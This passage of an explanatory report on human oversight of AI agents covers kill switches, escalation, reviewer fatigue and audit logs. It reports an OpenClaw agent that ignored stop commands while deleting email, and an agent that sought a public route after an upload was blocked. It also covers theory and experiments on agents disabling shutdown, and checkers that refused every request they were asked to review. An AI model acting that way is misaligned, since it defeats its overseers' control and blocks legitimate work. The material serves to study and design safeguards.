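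Even a supervisor who can always withdraw autonomy may do so too late. In another of Gopinath's examples, two agents share a budget of 10, but the supervisor will sign only for totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2 with the supervisor's signature. The second receives autonomy and spends 6, which the shared budget allows, before the supervisor withdraws its autonomy. The total remains 8, which the supervisor would never have signed for. The wholesaler should therefore limit its agent's spending to an amount the business could afford to lose before the manager can react.

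## Stopping an agent that is already running

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, posted that an agent had been deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini. Yue had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing older text with a shorter version that omitted her instruction.

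Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. It stopped only when she ran to the computer and killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The extent of the damage is unclear. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

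Yue saw the problem and had the right to stop the agent, but her messages did not stop it. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her commands among the phrases that abort a run if the phrase is the entire message. By default, other messages sent during a run only steer the agent the next time the software calls the model, so a message like "Please leave my inbox alone" might not stop it.

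Interruption is complete only when the halted agent is in a safe state, in which the system can remain without causing further harm until a person decides what to do next. The payments agent is in a safe state if no more transfers can go out, the company knows which transfers the bank has received, and the records are intact. An agent that crashes with six transfers still queued has halted without reaching a safe state.

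### Whether the stop arrives in time

A stop prevents an effect only if

detection time + decision time + propagation time < time left before commitment.

Suppose the agent puts a transfer to a fraudster in the company's outgoing queue. Monitoring software takes 40 seconds to flag it, the finance manager takes two minutes to decide, and the stop command takes 20 seconds to reach the queue, three minutes in total. If the queue holds each transfer for one minute, the money leaves two minutes before the command arrives. With a five-minute hold, the command arrives with two minutes to spare.

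The 60-second hold would be too short even if software imposed the stop without asking anyone, because detection and propagation would still take the full 60 seconds. The company would have to detect the problem sooner, deliver the stop faster or lengthen the hold.

The stop signal also has to reach the system that will carry out the agent's actions. Suppose the agent queues a bad transfer every 50 seconds and has queued four when the stop arrives. If each transfer is held for 60 seconds before it is sent, three have already gone out. If the hold is five minutes, all four are still waiting, but they will go out anyway unless the stop cancels them as well as halting the agent.

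Any of the three stages can fail. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for any of them. Yue's commands failed at propagation. Perez reviews accidents with older machines that show failures at the other two. In 2014, alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas, but the operators attributed the high pressure to a familiar, harmless problem, and a gas release killed four workers. In February 2026, an escalator in a Massachusetts station trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This suggests that organisations can shorten decisions by telling people beforehand that they may act, although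 one case cannot prove that the campaign worked.

Monitors can sometimes detect a problem before the harmful action, because agents often drift out of bounds through a series of small, plausible steps. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The time this leaves to stop the agent depends on how fast it acts.

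### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice and that the phrase "kill switch" obscures this. His theory covers four questions: what people can technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence triggers a stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He compares the answers for four types of system.

| System | Technical means | Authority | Trigger | Whose knowledge counts |
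|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | A button that works at once and is generally safe | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
| Process plant | A staged shutdown in a fixed order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | Alarms, brakes and signals that staff must coordinate | Passengers, drivers and controllers, each in part | Rules for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
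| AI agents | Several partial stops | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each in part | Mostly the regulated firm's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

Of the older systems, the railway is the most like an agent, because stopping one train affects others on the same line. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. A company could apply the same rule to an agent by having the harness pause whenever it loses contact with the system that supervises it.

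Railways also show why the person who orders a stop needs a reply. On current trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, since it may be safer to continue to the next platform. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

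The one difference Perez sees between agents and the older systems is that a capable agent could work out how people might stop it and act to prevent them. But Yue's case can be explained without this. She had the authority, a visible trigger and the relevant knowledge, but no way to stop the agent from her phone. For most companies, that more ordinary failure is probably the one to fix first.

### What keeps running after a stop

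Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent. Different firms usually control them, and a halt at any one is incomplete.

| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still run |
| The connection to a tool | Deployer | The harness may retry or use another route |
| The server running the harness | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone can start the harness again elsewhere |
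| The servers running the model | Model provider | The harness keeps running, with tool calls under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing export rules control who can buy chips, not what runs on them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere persist, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

The list is not complete. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents communicated through a shared repository of software components, so cutting off that channel would have been another way to intervene.

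Agents that delegate work are harder to stop. An OpenClaw agent can start subagents, and those subagents can start their own, up to five levels deep by default. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that killing the parent agent does not recall its subagents, parallel threads or the keys it has distributed. Shutting down all of these processes would still leave the keys valid until someone revoked them.

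OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes three ways to stop an agent, each with different effects. Typing "/stop" in the chat aborts the agent's work, clears its queue and cancels its active subagents. A program that sends the ordinary abort request without naming a run does not stop the subagents. Another request stops the whole session and its subagents but clears queued messages only if the caller sets an extra option. An operator in a hurry could easily choose a command that leaves work running.

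Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background can also keep running after someone stops a parent run. The documented remedy is to ask the agent to kill them, so stopping them depends on the model again. However, OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, with the number of subagents that stopped and the number that did not. This is much more useful to an operator than a message confirming only that the stop command arrived.

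The wholesaler could test what its own stop fails to halt. Staff could start a payment run with several subagents on a copy of the system, order a stop halfway through, and watch the queue and a simulated bank for an hour. Any transfer that still arrived would reveal a path the stop had missed.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's finding that nothing stopped about 80% of harmful AI systems comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Using a summary and up to eight reports for each incident, the models classified whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and what could have stopped it.

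Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. Of these, 972 had no stop. In the other 241, people and institutions did most of the stopping:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
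| A technical stop acting in real time | 32 |

The 80% figure is not the failure rate of AI stops in general, because a system that somebody stops before it does harm is less likely to reach the database. Perez also did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, when a security robot knocked over a small child in 2016, the shopping centre took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop.

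Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had a means of stopping available that nobody used. In the other 632, a means of stopping was possible but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. This split depends heavily on one coding rule, which classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps and which Claude cited in 331 of the 506 cases.

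The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited supervision. Somebody or something stopped the system in 32% of the 120 agentic incidents, compared with 18% of incidents involving non-agentic systems. Among the agentic cases where a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology and only five lacked the authority. However, those 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system, so they give little evidence about agents that handle email or payments.

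The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system and in 60% on what could have stopped it. The scores were 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This scale understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five. The models were even less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was, so he reports the findings on agents with caution.

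The main result is more robust. Both models coded 677 incidents identically, without any later correction, and 82.6% of these had no stop.

### What existing rules require

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. California's act, one of the other four, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

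Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can order a suspension. Article 14 of the EU act requires a way to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, though Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

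None of the forty sets out the order in which to stop an agent's parts or the conditions for restarting it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or deployment, but not for halting a model already in use. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Congress has not enacted it. A company that rents an agent would therefore be wise to have its contract specify how the agent will be stopped and restarted, and who is on call at night.

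### Why willingness to stop is hard to specify

A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. It tries neither to prevent its principal from stopping it nor to provoke a stop. This behavior is harder to specify than it sounds because it conflicts with the usual description of a goal-directed agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected score.

Suppose such an agent scores 10 points for finishing a payment run and 4 if someone stops it halfway, and loses 1 point for disabling the stop. Disabling the stop and finishing the run gives it 9 points, which is better than 4, so it disables the stop. It does this only because a stopped agent cannot finish the run, not because its goal includes survival.

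A fixed penalty for interfering fails when the task is valuable enough. A penalty of 6 deters the agent when it reduces the value of interference to 3, but if another run is worth 100, interference gives 93 and the agent disables the stop again. Benavoli and colleagues, whose work Perez summarises, prove that on an ordinary scale of value the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. They propose ranking obedience to a stop above every other objective, so that no task can outweigh it. The surrounding systems must still cope with the change to a safe state.

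Another approach is to compensate the agent for being stopped. If it receives 6 extra points whenever someone stops it, it scores 10 either way and has no reason to give up points to interfere. If the designers misjudge and give it 7, it scores more by being stopped than by finishing, so it may cause trouble in order to be stopped. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved more generally that agents satisfying seemingly modest conditions often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive. Orseau and Armstrong found that agents that learn from rewards can similarly learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them.

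The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes keeping the agent uncertain about its objective. A person's attempt to switch it off is then evidence that it is doing the wrong thing, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. This works only as long as the agent remains uncertain. Vincent Conitzer suggests instead making shutdown the agent's main goal. A weak system could not achieve that goal and would do its assigned work instead, while one capable enough to escape its containment would switch itself off. The scheme assumes that developers would then stop building stronger systems.

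Language models have no explicit table of scores, so these results apply to them only to the extent that they behave like agents that do. Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled experiments. Perez cautions that those scenarios were stylised, that the models often suspected a test, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. He classed two of his 1,213 incidents as involving a system that resisted a stop. Corrigibility is hard to specify, which is one more reason to keep the means of stopping an agent outside its model.

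### The harm a stop can do

Stopping a system can itself cause an accident. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it. The train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

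A payment system can depend on a running agent in a similar way. Suppose the payments agent renews the hold on a suspicious transfer every hour, and the queue sends any transfer whose hold has expired. If someone halted the agent, the hold would expire and the money would go to the fraudster. The company should have the queue block transfers whose holds have expired, so that the money stays in the account whether or not the agent is running.

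Standards for industrial machinery distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. The wholesaler needs both options. If an attacker controls the agent, staff should cut it off at once and accept that some records will be incomplete. If the agent is only misreading invoices, the harness could refuse new transfers, record the result of any already at the bank, and then shut down. Someone will have to choose under pressure, so the company should write down beforehand which situations call for which kind of stop.

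A stop also interrupts useful work. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while an AI system is out of action. For the wholesaler, this could be a clerk with separate bank access who can pay urgent invoices by hand. Without such a fallback, the finance manager has a reason to hesitate before ordering a stop, which lengthens the decision time.

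### Restarting

Aviation has a much more developed procedure for restarting than AI does. After two fatal crashes, US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. The order set no date for the aircraft's return. Regulators lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

The AI company Anthropic followed a similar sequence in 2026 without any law requiring it. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the bypass and restored access in stages, redeploying Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Perez proposes that emergency stop orders state the conditions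 for resuming and who may certify that a system meets them. The orders would also expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

The most immediate danger in restarting an agent is that it will repeat an action. Suppose the stop arrives after the bank has accepted an €8,400 transfer but before the harness has recorded it. The company's records still show the invoice as unpaid, so a restarted agent would pay it again. According to OpenClaw's documentation, subagents interrupted by a restart check uncertain tool outcomes before continuing. They resume only if the software can restore the original operator's current authority. Work that a user has explicitly stopped does not resume automatically.

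The wholesaler could adopt stricter rules for payments:

- Staff compare every transfer in the interrupted run with the bank's own records and mark it as paid, unpaid or unknown. The agent does not touch the unknown ones.
- Someone identifies why the stop was necessary and shows on a copy of the system that the correction works.
- The company issues a new credential and asks for fresh approval of any transfer still waiting.
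- A named manager, who is not responsible for finishing the payment run on time, authorises the restart.

The agent could then begin with a few small invoices to established suppliers, under a longer hold than usual.

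## Escalating a decision to a person

Once the payments agent is running again, it will eventually reach a payment that it should not decide on alone. The company can bring in a person through a checkpoint or escalation. Safin and Balta define a checkpoint as a pause that happens every time at a fixed step, however good the agent's output is. They define escalation as the agent stopping when it judges that it cannot or should not continue. A gate can also escalate, by holding any payment that meets a condition the company has set.

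A finance manager who signs off the whole payment run every Monday is providing a checkpoint. Under escalation, the manager would see only invoices with new bank details. A checkpoint works even if nothing has flagged a problem, but most of the payments the manager reviews will be correct, which encourages quick approval. Escalation takes less of the manager's time, but the manager never sees a problem that neither the agent nor the gate recognises.

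Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that emails incoming documents to the responsible department. Its designers considered having an expert approve every dispatch. As the system's accuracy improved, they dropped that checkpoint and sent the expert only the documents that the system classified with low confidence. This suited the task because a department that receives the wrong document can pass it on, whereas a fraudster who receives a payment won't return it.

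### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | What can detect it | Example | How detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | A gate with a list of actions that are hard to undo | A first payment to a new account | The list omits an action |
| Uncertainty | The model, or software that estimates its confidence | An invoice that names two bank accounts | The model is confident and wrong |
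| Exceeded limit | A gate that compares the request with the agent's authority | An invoice for €14,000 | Nobody set a limit on the thing that matters |

Irreversibility alone is too broad a trigger for the wholesaler, because almost every released payment is hard to recover. The company could instead escalate payments that are both irreversible and unusual.

Uncertainty is the hardest trigger to detect, because the model often has to recognize that its own work may be wrong. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent consult its rules before every consequential action and then proceed, correct itself or escalate. They acknowledge that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so this check can supplement a gate but not replace one.

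Repeated refusals are another useful trigger for escalation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a separate model, instead of the user, checks the coding agent's riskier actions. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. An agent that is blocked repeatedly may have misunderstood its task or come under an attacker's influence.

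### What the reviewer needs to see

Many approval prompts don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

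Showing everything does not solve this. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when the display listed all the agent's steps with summaries in between. For the invoice with new bank details, the manager needs something much shorter:

- The effect: €8,400 will go to an account the company has never paid, and the bank may be unable to recover it.
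- The reason for the pause: the account number differs from the one in the supplier file.
- The evidence: the invoice, the order and the file entry themselves.
- The options: reject the payment, approve it, or keep it on hold while someone calls the supplier on a number already on file.
- The deadline, and what happens if nobody answers.

The agent's own argument for paying should come at the end of the escalation, if it appears at all. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated checker so that the agent cannot talk the checker into approving something. Human reviewers can be persuaded too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

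### When nobody answers

If the manager does not reply, the gate should treat the silence as a refusal, since a late payment is easier to correct than a wrong one. If silence counted as approval, every pending payment would go through while the manager was on holiday, and an attacker could get a false invoice paid by sending it at night. *Bounded Loops* (2026) similarly advises that automated gates refuse by default whatever they cannot check. When Claude Code's auto mode runs without a user to ask, it follows the same principle by ending the program once it reaches the limit on blocked actions.

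Refusal by default can also block much legitimate work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, replaced the model behind Claude Code's checker with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. Unauthorised actions that got through fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model declined to answer all 197 requests that needed its closer review, and Claude Code counts a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

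The wholesaler therefore needs a deputy and an agreed response time, so that requests rarely go unanswered. It also needs a different default for cases where waiting is dangerous, as it is with the power grids and chemical plants discussed earlier.

### Continuing with other work

While one payment waits, the agent can take any step that would be right whichever way the manager decides. In a run of 40 invoices, it can make the other 39 payments if the company's account can cover all 40. If the account cannot, the agent should set aside the disputed €8,400 before paying the rest. Until the manager decides, it should not tell the supplier that the money is on the way or mark the order as settled.

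Safin and Balta describe a funding-search tool that works similarly. It matches applicants with public programmes. When it cannot establish eligibility, it marks the result as unconfirmed and leaves the judgement to the applicant, without holding up the clear matches.

An agent that keeps working may look for another way to get the result it could not achieve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check stopped it. The wholesaler's hold should therefore cover the whole invoice, so that the agent cannot resubmit the payment under a new reference.

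### What Anthropic measured

The same announcement, published in August 2026, reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of approval requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor.

The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

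Anthropic describes these commands only as "clearly dangerous" and publishes no list or more precise definition. Its earlier engineering post indicates what auto mode is meant to block: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The trial's result therefore applies to commands that an expert would recognise as dangerous from the text. It does not show how well people or software detect a command that looks ordinary but goes beyond what the user wants.

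The testers also had less reason to be careful than they would have had with their own code. The announcement does not report how many safe commands either side blocked in the trial, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The engineering post gives some error rates for an earlier version of the checker, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

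Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because a model graded the harm and users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

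### Ten dangerous commands

Of ten commands like those in the trial, people would stop one or two and auto mode would stop about nine. Using both should stop slightly more. If their errors were independent, together they would stop 1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.89), or about 90.5%, of such commands.

| Who checks | Stopped, of 1,053 | Stopped, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| People | 143 | 1.4 |
| Auto mode | 937 | 8.9 |
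| Both, if their errors were independent | About 953 | 9.05 |
| Both, from the trial's results | 943 | 8.96 |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that people stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their errors were independent of auto mode's, people would have stopped about 16. The shortfall suggests that some of the commands auto mode missed also looked harmless to people. The overlap in errors could be even greater in everyday use, because people have less reason to read a command they know software has already approved.

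Even a 90.5% success rate is low for irreversible actions. If the outcomes for the ten commands were independent, the chance of stopping all ten would be 0.905¹⁰, or about 37%. A company that needs better protection has to make the commands less harmful, for example with narrower credentials or a holding period.

### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that using agents contributes to poor review. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which observed that people who hand routine work to a machine lose the practice they need when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that constant prompts from agents wear down people's attention, that people's skills decline through disuse, and that people lose awareness of what is going on because they no longer follow the work closely.

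The decline in Anthropic's trial and an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) are good evidence for lost attention. In the experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and after most of the failures they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

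A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at best.

The evidence for lost skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, along with studies of weaker critical thinking and developers' own reports of losing touch with their code. None of this measures how someone's ability to oversee an agent changes over months of use. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, more skilled programmers fixed more defects, which suggests that skill matters, but frequent users of agents did no worse than infrequent users.

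Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, models may learn to write confident summaries that discourage closer reading. The steps are plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate the whole loop in a deployed agent.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often faster than a person can follow. But the programming experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice may explain part of the gain, but people can evidently improve when they learn what they missed.

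Many of the paper's proposed remedies would provide this sort of feedback or protect reviewers' attention. A company can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, group related actions into one review, rotate staff and enforce breaks. It can also have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without an agent. At the wholesaler, the manager could match a few invoices by hand each month, and a colleague could occasionally insert a fake request for payment to a new account. The remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them as a package for agents.

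### Three positions on approval

Some people want a person to approve every irreversible action, because a person may know something that no rule covers. If they are right, reviewers should catch a useful share of what automated checks miss, and keep doing so as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's trial is evidence against both predictions, but it is not conclusive. Claude Code asks for approval of many routine commands, and a reviewer who saw only irreversible ones might read them more carefully.

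Other evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, but they knew that it was a test, and about a third of the commands were threats. People seem to look harder when they expect to find something, so they may catch a smaller share of threats in settings where threats are rare.

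A second position is that people should set boundaries in advance and leave automated checks to enforce them. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a company that sells customer-service agents, describes approval as a queue that people learn to clear. It cites an agent that was asked to get its user a place in a gym class and cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the waiting list. Unless argues that a permission prompt would not have helped, because the action looked like the booking the user wanted. However, a prompt that mentioned cancelling a stranger's place might have worked. A booking system that let members cancel only their own places would have prevented the problem without asking anyone.

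If this position is right, protection should hold steady during long sessions and depend on how fully people state the limits. Auto mode's constant block rate fits the first prediction. Yang and colleagues tested the second on the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Given ordinary requests, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions outside the task's scope. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without specifying whose, and the agent tried to delete another person's.

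These results differ greatly from Anthropic's 89%, mainly because they concern a different kind of danger. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rates on the same recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in view, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

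Those rules were unusually good because the researchers derived them from the benchmark's answer key. In Yan's experiment, described earlier, people who wrote their own standing rules blocked fewer excessive actions than people who decided case by case. Well-written boundaries work well, but ordinary users may need a lot of help writing them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by checks that block too much may switch them off or grant the agent broader permissions.

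The third position reserves approval for rare, high-stakes cases. It predicts that people will review more carefully when they receive fewer requests, so that asking less often can prevent more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how this could work in a simulation. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests. After request number ℓ, reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

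With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward. In a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64% of the actions let through 42%. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real people.

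A serious argument against escalating only high-stakes decisions is that people watching a reliable system are worst at catching rare events, as Mitchell and colleagues emphasise. Something also has to select those decisions, and a person cannot catch a grave action that the selection misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its trial did not test how well they do this.

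There is strong evidence against asking a person about every command, and fairly strong evidence that explicit boundaries help. There is little evidence on whether someone who receives three or four serious requests a week will read them properly. For the wholesaler, the most defensible arrangement is to let gates handle payments of matched invoices to accounts on file, and to require the manager's approval only for new bank details and payments over the limit. The planted requests would then show whether the manager is reading the approval requests.

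### Reviewers who can only take the blame

Suppose the wholesaler instead has a clerk approve 300 payments in an eight-hour day. The clerk has 96 seconds for each, without a break. If one goes to a fraudster, the clerk's name is on the approval, even though the company made careful review impossible. This is the "liability sponge" problem described earlier, and each of the three positions can produce it. A manager who sees only four requests a week can't review them properly either if each one concerns a financing deal the manager cannot understand.

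Mitchell and colleagues warn that users will certify actions whose consequences they cannot anticipate. Their proposals on job design address this. Reviewers should have the expertise to judge the request, should not benefit personally from approving it, and should not have output targets that penalize them for taking time. They also need real authority to refuse, which a clerk does not have if holding up a payment requires the sales director's permission.

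A reviewer who has all of this and approves without reading does bear some responsibility. To distinguish this reviewer from the clerk, the company needs to know how many requests the reviewer faced, what each one showed, and whether anyone in the role had ever refused one. Planted errors can help too, but Mitchell and colleagues caution that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that managers may use for other purposes. If the clerk misses most of the planted errors, the company should first shorten the queue.

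## Auditing who authorised what

The wholesaler in the earlier example paid €8,400 to a fraudster on Monday at 11:20 and found out on Thursday, when the real supplier asked for its money. No record could have stopped that transfer. But the fraudster's account is now in the supplier file, so the agent would send the next payment there too. Before the next payment run, the wholesaler can find out who changed the bank details, ask the bank to trace the money, correct the file and withdraw the agent's authority to pay that supplier. How quickly it can do this depends on what it recorded on Monday.

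### From an activity log to a record of the decision

Most business software keeps an activity log, which lists operations and their times. The wholesaler's log might contain this entry:

> Monday 11:20. Transfer, €8,400. User: finance manager. Status: success.

The entry is misleading because the agent made the transfer with the manager's bank login while the manager was in a meeting. An investigator would question the wrong person first, and would not learn that the bank details were only twenty minutes old.

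In the TechFinitive opinion piece *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, the software founder Petr Svoboda separates four roles that such an entry combines. The actor carried out the action. The delegator gave the actor its authority. The authorisation mechanism allowed this particular action, and the accountable owner accepted the risk of letting an agent take actions of this kind. The distinction is useful because each role calls for a different fix. The company might need to fix the agent, narrow its authority, change a rule in the authorisation mechanism or reconsider whether to automate these payments at all.

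Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that a record of the final action may show that it happened without showing whether the agent had authority for it. They want investigators to be able to trace the chain of delegation back to the principal. Haryanto similarly writes in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* that an auditor should be able to reconstruct why a system made a recommendation, under whose mandate, within which constraints and on what evidence.

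A good entry for the same transfer would let someone outside the company do this without interviewing anyone:

| Field | Good entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | €8,400 to the account ending 4471, for invoice 2093 | Whether the bank did what the company requested |
| Agent identity | Payments agent, Monday's run, software version 3.2 | Which program acted |
| Accountable owner | Finance director | Who accepted the risk of unattended payments |
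| Grant and version | Matched invoices up to €10,000, to accounts on file; version 6, issued by the finance manager | What authority the agent had that day |
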